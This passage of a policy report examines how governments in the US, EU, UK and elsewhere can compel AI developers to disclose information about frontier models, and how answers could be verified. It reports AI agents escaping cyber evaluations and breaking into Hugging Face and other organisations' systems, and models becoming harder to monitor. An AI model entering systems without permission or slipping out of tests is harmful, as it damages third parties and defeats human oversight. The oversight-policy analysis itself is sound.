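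Officials therefore very probably knew more about Fable at the end of June than at the start. Lutnick's statements describe promises and joint work, but do not show whether Anthropic handed over test results, usage logs or a version without safeguards. His use of the word "approve" is also awkward for the White House, which says it does not approve private companies' releases.

The order may have interfered with testing by allies. It applied to every foreign person, so on its face it covered the staff of UK AISI. UK AISI would have needed a licence or some other arrangement to keep examining the two models through Anthropic's service. This is an inference from the order's scope, since public accounts do not describe what happened to the institute's access.

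### The White House Accord

By September the administration was presenting its approach as cooperation. When the White House Accord on Super Intelligence was unveiled on 29 September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports. Leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it. Their promises of internal controls and outside audits appear to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

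The companies agreed on some dates when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
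| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These steps should produce useful records inside the companies, including some that do not exist now. But none of the listed milestones requires a company to show the government its auditor's findings. Officials may ask for them, and if a company refused, the Commerce Department could demand them under section 705.

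Some information is already reaching officials. At the December meeting, they repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". To make that assessment responsibly, the government would almost certainly have needed technical details of the discoveries, most likely from the companies. The White House did not say in its statement how the government got them.

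### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy and manages the government's dealings with AI companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Department of Defense. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it has to rely on persuasion or on powers that other bodies hold.

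The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the President's science advisers will write a report for the Force on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account.

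The Force has mainly asked for information about incidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In the same week as the meeting, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The warning suggests that officials thought at least one company had reported a problem too late. Michael is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

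In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael also vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. The Commerce Department, which is not among the Force's four leaders, would have to impose such controls. But developers saw the department do so in June, so they are likely to take the threat seriously even if they doubt that it is legal.

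On 4 November Michael promised to publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two". He said the aim was to give the public confidence in the companies, and warned that Congress might otherwise pass a law that "could kill the industry" (Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). A good list would help companies distinguish legal duties from requests. It could also weaken the Force's bargaining position if it showed that few existing laws require developers to report incidents.

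### More information, less candour, or both?

Pressure has almost certainly given the government some information sooner than it would otherwise have had it. The clearest examples are the two weeks of joint work on Fable and OpenAI's decision in June to preview GPT-5.6 for officials and tell them which partners would receive it. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe such government access "should become the long-term default". In both cases, the information was about a particular model that officials were already worried about. There is no sign that pressure has given them the regular, comparable reports on training plans that BIS wanted in 2024.

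Evidence of reduced candour is harder to find, because outsiders cannot see what a company decides not to mention. But companies do have less legal incentive to be candid in informal talks. A company commits an offence if it wilfully leaves out something a section 705 demand covers. In an informal conversation, it is still not allowed to lie, but it can often stay silent about anything officials forget to ask. Informal talks may also lack the confidentiality that section 705(d) guarantees, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep answers short.

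The appeals court's decision may add to this caution. ETV Bharat reports that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". The company had been open about how it trained the model, and the government used what it said to justify excluding it. Other suppliers may now describe their safety training more vaguely, although none is known to have done so.

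Threats can encourage developers to report incidents or discourage them from doing so. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into another company's computers. Reporting this would cost the developer $10 million in investigations and delays, and hiding it would cost $200 million if officials found out. On cost alone, the developer should report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent (10 ÷ 200). If officials respond to honest reports by suspending the model, and this raises the cost of reporting to $100 million, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Officials could lower it to 10 per cent by raising the penalty for concealment to $1 billion, but they would do better to bring the cost of reporting back down.

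The Force's warning about late notification makes hiding an incident riskier, which should encourage companies to report. The Fable order may have discouraged them. Another company reported the weakness, so developers cannot tell whether officials would have treated Anthropic more leniently if it had come forward first, and the government has not publicly promised leniency to companies that do.

The public has also been learning less from the government. Days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy. Outside researchers could have compared published assessments with companies' own claims, and might have noticed what a company under pressure had left out.

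## What other laws let governments demand information about AI models?

European Union law specifies more fully than US law what officials may demand from an AI developer. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require documents, answers and access to the model. The Commission's AI Office received these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

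Until then, the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos directly. UK AISI had no legal power over Anthropic either, so its access must have come from its relationship with the company and its reputation as a tester.

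### What the Commission can ask

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's order. A cluster running at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would pass the Act's threshold in under three days.

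The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a large model before its developer has finished training it. If a company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act requires from an AI model's provider, and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

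Article 91 of the EU AI Act has a narrower purpose than section 705 of the Defense Production Act, because the European Commission cannot use it simply to study the industry. But the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the dangers, so the Commission can ask how well a model performs at cyberattacks. It does not need to connect the question to military supply, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did in 2024.

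The fines are also much larger. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The fines apply to negligent violations as well as deliberate ones, but the article does not provide for prison, which an executive might face under section 705.

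### Getting access to the model itself

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets officials examine a model directly, while section 705 leaves unclear whether officials can do so. The AI Office can examine a model to check compliance when the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

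Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left room for argument about model weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) resolved most of that uncertainty in July by allowing the Commission to request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

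The regulation also lets the Commission specify how fast the model must respond and how much work it must handle, so a developer cannot grant access and then limit testers to only a few requests. The executive order behind the American reviews contains no such rule. The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would record what officials do, which should prevent the developer from seeing their test questions. Officials would still have to trust the company to switch it off if the model stayed on its servers.

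The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the provider, or with any competing provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the evaluation from conflicts of interest, but it may exclude some of the most capable testers, since specialist firms often make their money evaluating models for developers. The Commission has some discretion, because such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert.

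Giving the Commission access to a model could also conflict with American law. If the Commerce Department again restricted foreign access to a model, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, the developer could face an EU fine for refusing access and US penalties for granting it. The Commission would probably have to negotiate with the US government before it could test the model.

### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

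The Commission sent its first requests in late August, probably on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the AI Office, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

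Leading developers received questions about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. More than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data received separate questions about how they complied with copyright law.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which has caused some doubt about whether companies had to reply. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, makes no such exception. It requires that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply, so the requests were probably binding despite their title.

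Nobody has had to test the point. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that every company had answered and that officials were analysing the replies. The Commission has not published the replies.

By then, officials were more worried about AI agents that had escaped from tests. During a cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic later found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. When asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

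Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the European Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and had found no breach. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the companies, which may suggest more than had happened.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

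Virkkunen's explanation for these questions shows how little a reporting duty can achieve alone. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked a full picture. She added in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Fines for hiding incidents cannot make companies report the ones they have not noticed.

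The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 to demand access to a model. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, call for the Commission to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also object that much of the system depends on what developers declare about themselves. Officials have a reasonable case for waiting, since they had the answers to their requests for at most a few months and need them to decide which model to examine. But the longer they wait, the more likely it is that a newer model will have replaced the one the answers describe.

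### Does the AI Act cover unreleased models?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission therefore had no authority over the July incidents. A Commission official read the Act differently in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped from the test and affected the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the dispute over the Commission's authority.

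The Commission's reading has practical appeal, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But the exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and an escape does not obviously count as doing so. The Commission's position is stronger if the agents ran on a version of a model that Europeans could already buy. The exclusion also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but a company whose agent escaped by accident would deny that it had been running such a test.

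It is also debated whether the Act covers a model that a company's staff use every day but that no customer can buy. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments on both sides and considers the question open. The Act's introductory text says the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that some internal uses could be covered. For example, if an internal model writes much of the code for a company's public products, the Commission could argue that it is essential to them. The company could reply that the model is a research tool, and the Act also exempts models whose sole purpose is research.

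The uncertainty matters because developers may use a model for a long time before releasing it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A company could also keep its most capable model off the EU market. Most of the Act would then not apply to that model, but Europeans would still be exposed to any attack it made possible.

### What Britain can demand

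UK AISI has no general power to compel a company to hand over a model or answer questions. Ministers can demand information under other laws, but Parliament wrote those powers for different purposes.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government review takeovers and some purchases of assets, including intellectual property. AI is one of 17 sensitive fields in which a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than a quarter of a company. Under section 19, a minister can require any person to provide information the government needs for its work under the Act, as long as the demand is proportionate. Someone who refuses without a reasonable excuse can face up to two years in prison.

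These powers depend on a deal, such as a takeover or a licence. In 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, so they could presumably question a British AI laboratory that wanted to license a model's weights abroad. They could also allow a takeover on condition that the buyer gave officials regular reports. But if an American developer trains a dangerous model and releases it in Britain without buying or selling a stake in anything, the Act gives ministers little power to demand information about it.

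Britain has no close equivalent of section 705. The Defence Reform Act 2014 obliges suppliers to report their costs on large defence contracts awarded without competition, which would show what a model cost the Ministry of Defence but not what it could do. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations on almost any subject if an emergency has begun or is about to begin and existing law is inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers could probably use the Act to order a developer to disclose information about a model that was attacking hospitals. No government has ever used these powers, and they would be useless for routine monitoring.

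Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a power that comes closer to testing. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require an online service to show, remotely and in real time, how its systems work or how they perform in a test. The power covers some chatbots, but Ofcom can use it only for its online safety duties, such as protecting children from harmful content. It is a useful precedent for an AI law because Parliament has accepted that a regulator may need to watch a system run as well as read about it.

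Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government has not yet introduced a bill to create them, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed none. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with a single regulator. A short bill could give UK AISI a legal right to information and access, but it might also make developers more guarded with an institute that has so far benefited from their voluntary cooperation.

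### Canada, Japan and China

Canada has its own Defence Production Act, passed in 1951. It requires the procurement minister to examine the country's sources of "defence supplies" and organise them where necessary. This would give the minister a reason to question an AI company that sold to the armed forces. The Act's clearest inspection powers apply to "controlled goods", mainly weapons and military technology. Inspectors can enter sites, question people and demand records. They would have trouble applying these powers to a general-purpose model unless the developer had adapted it for a weapon. Canada does not appear to have used the Act to question an AI developer.

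A more suitable Canadian law, the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have let a minister demand records and order audits of AI systems, but it died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Japan's 2023 defence industry law lets the defence ministry survey military suppliers about their supply chains. The law requires suppliers only to try to answer, and there is no sign that Japan has used it to question AI developers about their models.

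Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Officials can also inspect the service later and require the company to explain its training data and methods. Companies have filed hundreds of services, so Chinese officials examine far more models than their American or European counterparts do. But the assessments concentrate on forbidden political content, discrimination and privacy, and a model can do well on these while being very good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that companies don't offer to the Chinese public, so a filing would reveal little about a laboratory's internal research.

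### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

Section 6(b) of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, like section 705, lets officials question a company without suspecting it of anything. The commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to file "special reports" about their business. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Morton Salt*, the 1950 case that also set the usual test for section 705 demands. Like BIS, the commission needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies, but it can question every frontier developer without that approval because there are fewer than ten.

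The commission has used section 6(b) on AI companies at least twice. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies could gain sensitive technical and business information about the developers they funded. A cloud provider may therefore hold records about a developer's model, which makes it worth questioning too. In September 2025 the commission asked seven companies how they tested and monitored companion chatbots, especially for effects on children.

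An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. If it is using section 6(b), it will probably produce a study of the industry. If it suspects that a company has broken the law, for example by making misleading claims about safety, it can issue civil investigative demands, which require documents and testimony for a specific case. The inquiry may also strengthen the Super Intelligence Force, because the commission's chairman is one of the force's leaders.

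A company that ignores a special report order faces a small penalty of several hundred dollars a day, starting 30 days after a formal notice. The commission can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the court would risk much heavier penalties. Section 6(b) does not mention running a model or taking a copy, so the commission would face the same arguments about access as BIS.

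Congressional committees can ask for almost anything that could help them write laws. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), and later held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that a committee may not investigate people's affairs just to expose them. A question about why a model escaped its test environment would easily meet this standard while Congress is considering AI bills. Companies' secrets have less protection here than under section 705, because a committee can publish what it receives and courts will rarely stop it.

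Congressional subpoenas are slow to enforce. Contempt of Congress can bring up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it may not want to help a committee that is investigating the administration's dealings with a company. A committee can instead go to court with its chamber's support, but the case can take months or years. Most committees therefore begin with letters and hearings. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in. No committee is publicly known to have subpoenaed a developer about a frontier model's capabilities.

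That could change in January 2027. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who largely control subpoenas. They are also more likely than their predecessors to ask for records of what developers told the White House. Contractors must now report requests of this kind to the administration.

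### State laws that make developers report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report information without being asked. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default.

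SB 53 is therefore clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that have never gone on sale. But the state receives only a summary, and the developer decides how to assess the risk.

California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If an agent broke into another company's computers during a cyber evaluation but injured nobody, the incident might not meet either condition, in which case the developer would not have to report it to the state.

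New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. These sums are small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so companies probably comply more to avoid the embarrassment of a public lawsuit than to avoid the fine.

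California keeps the reports confidential but can share them with the federal government. From 2027, its emergency office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Because the law covers so few companies, keeping them anonymous will limit how much detail the summary can include.

### How the powers compare

The table covers the main powers. "Unreleased models" means models that no customer can yet use.

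| Power | Who may ask | What triggers it | Unreleased models | Access to the model itself | Main penalty | Use on AI developers so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | A compliance check; for access, insufficient answers or a systemic risk | Disputed | Yes, including weights | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information since August 2026; no known demand for access |
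| Section 705, Defense Production Act | BIS | A purpose under the Act | Yes, for information | Untested | Fine, a year in prison, or both | One survey, in January 2024 |
| Section 6(b), FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission | A study of business practices; no suspicion needed | Yes, for information | No express power | Daily fines; contempt if a company defies a court | Studies of partnerships and companion chatbots |
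| Congressional subpoena | A committee of Congress | A legislative purpose | Yes, for information | Untested | Fine and up to a year in prison | No known subpoena about a frontier model's capabilities |
| California SB 53 | Developers report to the state automatically | A serious incident; regular summaries of internal risk | Yes | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers report to the state automatically | A serious incident | Probably | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in January 2027 |
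| UK National Security and Investment Act | A government minister | A takeover or purchase of assets | Only in connection with a deal | No express power | Up to two years in prison | None known to assess a frontier model's capabilities |
| Canada's Defence Production Act | Procurement minister; inspectors | Defence supply; controlled goods | Untested | Untested | Fines and prison for controlled-goods offences | None known |
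| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration | A public launch in China; later inspections | Only when a company prepares to launch | Officials can inspect the service | Warnings and suspension of the service | Hundreds of filings |

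## What should a government ask about new models today, and how could it check the answers?

Officials drafting an information demand must decide which companies have to answer, what to ask and when, how to check the answers, and who may read them. The Commerce Department made most of these choices in its 2024 proposal, when AI did much less of its developers' research than it does now.

### Which companies should have to answer?

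A government can apply a training compute threshold, like the one in the 2024 proposal, before a model exists, but the threshold misses models that developers train more efficiently or improve after training. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out that current systems get their abilities from the underlying model, the software around it and computing power together. The advocacy group therefore advised the White House to select developers for review rather than individual models.

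Research spending identifies developers more directly, and auditors can check it against a company's accounts. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, the basis for its draft bill, would apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, according to Baker Botts. It would not cover a new laboratory that had no product and spent $800 million a year on research, even if its model was as capable as Anthropic's. It also would not cover a small team that added dangerous capabilities to somebody else's open model.

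In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law with a lower spending threshold. The law would cover a developer that had at least begun training a model with 10²⁶ operations and had spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. A run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours on hardware like Nvidia's H100, which would cost roughly $139 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the price halved, the run would cost about $69 million, and a company that trained nothing else that year would no longer have to report, even though its model would be just as dangerous.

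The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would avoid this problem by setting several thresholds and having officials question any company that meets at least one. This would include some companies that pose little danger. For example, a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software could qualify on spending alone.

Measured capability is the reporting trigger closest to what officials care about, but somebody has to test the model first. It therefore gives no warning of a training run, and a company could delay its duty to report by testing less.

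A trigger based on internal use would cover models that a company never sells. "Internal use" could mean anything from one engineer's experiment to daily work by the whole staff, so officials would need to pick a specific event. A good choice would be the day an unreleased model first gets permission to change the company's code or start training runs, which auditors could find in access records. This trigger would still miss models that nobody was using, even though a spy could steal them.

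Officials can combine triggers, since none is sufficient alone. Once a year, they could use spending or compute to decide which companies to list, then require a report whenever a listed company begins a large training run or starts using a model internally. If tests showed that an unlisted company had an unusually capable model, officials could add that company by name.

### Questions that are hard to answer vaguely

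Officials will learn more from questions about dates, counts and records than from asking "Are your models safe?", which a company can truthfully answer in almost any way it likes.

Officials could ask a company about every large planned training run for which it has reserved chips. Reservations leave a record, which is useful because plans change and a company may disagree with officials about whether an idea is a plan.

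Officials can learn little from a single score on a dangerous-capability test about how hard the testers tried. They could ask for scores at three levels of effort. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of hacking tasks with $1,000 of computing, 35 per cent with $10,000 and 50 per cent with $100,000. The score is still climbing, so an attacker with more money would probably do better than 50 per cent. If the scores were 20, 48 and 50 per cent, extra computing would probably add little, although better tools might still raise the score. The company should also report which tools it gave the model, how many attempts it allowed and whether the safeguards were on.

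Questions about security should be equally specific. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to "maintain a robust security programme", a company spokesperson said in AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Almost any company could claim to have one, so a government could ask questions that are harder to answer vaguely, such as how many people and automated accounts can copy a model's weights, and how far outside testers got when they last tried to steal them. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to strengthen the security around its weights, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. An official would want to know which weaknesses the company was fixing, and whether its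 existing models had them too.

The word "incident" is hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. A questionnaire can avoid much of this problem by asking about specific events, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission. It should also ask how the company looks for such events, because a company that monitors few of its agents may honestly report none.

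### How much of the research does AI do?

A developer whose models do much of its research may improve them faster than officials expect, and its staff may understand less about how the next model was built. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to build new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). At the time, Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force was working out how the government should deal with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

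The group's August blueprint had set out terms for such disclosures. Developers would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of their research AI does. They would have to give figures that an auditor can check, above all the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, could only supplement these figures.

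Each filing would also describe human oversight. Developers would report what share of the AI's work a person examined, and whether:

- people can and do step in before the AI's work becomes part of wider research
- supervisors have few enough outputs to assess each one properly
- supervisors have the information and resources to check that the system is safe
- the review rules keep people in control of important decisions

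Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes penalising companies for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. The proposal would also protect companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith. This would remove one of the main reasons for companies to stay silent. For example, a developer could report that people had stopped checking most of the AI's work without being fined for the report itself.

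The compute figure needs careful rules about what counts as autonomous. Suppose agents design and run small experiments that use 10 per cent of a company's research computing. An agent also launches one large training run, designed by people, that uses another 60 per cent. The company could report 10 per cent or 70 per cent, depending on whether it counts the large run.

The share of work that people review can be misleading too. Suppose agents make 50,000 changes to a company's code in a quarter and people review 2 per cent of them, or 1,000. If 50 of the 50,000 contain a hidden flaw, the reviewers have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of those 50, even if they would recognise every flaw they saw. Officials should therefore ask both how many changes the company reviews and how it chooses them.

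METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has shown how hard this kind of evidence is to interpret. It had extensive access to Anthropic and found that, as of October 2026, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Officials would need figures for total research computing alongside the AI's share to judge which explanation is right.

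Most published criticism concerns self-improvement policy in general, but some of it applies to the group's proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its critique of an OpenAI framework, objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. This objection applies only partly to the proposal, because officials can count computing hours and human reviews without settling how fast AI is improving itself. They would still need a way to measure self-improvement to decide which changes are "material".

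In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, worries that fear of uncontrolled self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease, though developers have long used AI this way. But he opposes letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, and supports laws to prevent it. On his view, questions about oversight should matter more than questions about the share of computing. That seems right, since a company could let AI do 70 per cent of its research under close supervision, or 20 per cent with almost none.

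Another proposal in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. This tracking could reveal trends across the industry, but CAISI would still need detailed data from companies.

### Every quarter, or after every event?

Quarterly reports, as proposed in 2024, could miss most of a training run, as well as the model's internal use and public release. For example, a company might file on 15 July and 15 October 2026 and decide on 16 July to train a new model. The dates below are invented, but a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips could pass 10²⁶ operations in a 29-day run.

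| Date in 2026 | What the company does | When officials learn of it from quarterly reports | When they learn of it from notices due in four business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Starts a 29-day training run | 15 October | By 27 July |
| 20 August | Lets staff and research agents use the model | 15 October | By 26 August |
| 17 September | Releases the model to the public | 15 October, though the release is already public | 22 days or more after the notice of internal use |

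With quarterly reports alone, officials first hear about the model from the company's announcement and get the details four weeks later. Asking about future runs would not help, because the company had no plan when it filed in July. Real releases can come even faster. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Event-based notices would also fit better with limits on what new models may do inside a company. Anthropic now keeps a new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. A notice on 26 August would reach officials six days into such a period, leaving them eight days to respond. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would give officials time to run tests.

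American rules require listed companies to file both regular accounts and a separate form soon after important events. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the event form and a standing section on AI risk to the annual report. Anthropic has already disclosed, in a filing before its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. But these rules cover what matters to investors, so a company might not have to report an AI agent's escape that cost it nothing.

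When a company sends no notice, officials cannot tell whether it had nothing to report, forgot, or decided not to report. A government should therefore ask for both notices and quarterly reports. In each quarterly report, the company could list every notice it had sent and confirm that nothing else required one, so it would have to make a false statement to keep hiding an event.

### How to check the answers

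Officials can rerun some of the tests a company reports. Suppose a company submits 40 test results, eight of them false. If officials repeat five tests chosen at random, they have about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one false result, and with ten the chance rises to 92 per cent. If only one result is false, five reruns have a 12.5 per cent chance of including it, so officials should also pick the results that matter most to a decision. They must allow for random variation too, because two honest runs of a model that scores around 40 per cent on 100 tasks can easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points.

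Current law gives officials no clear right to repeat tests without the company's consent. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were discussing letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The bill was unlikely to pass, partly because President Trump had said existing powers were adequate.

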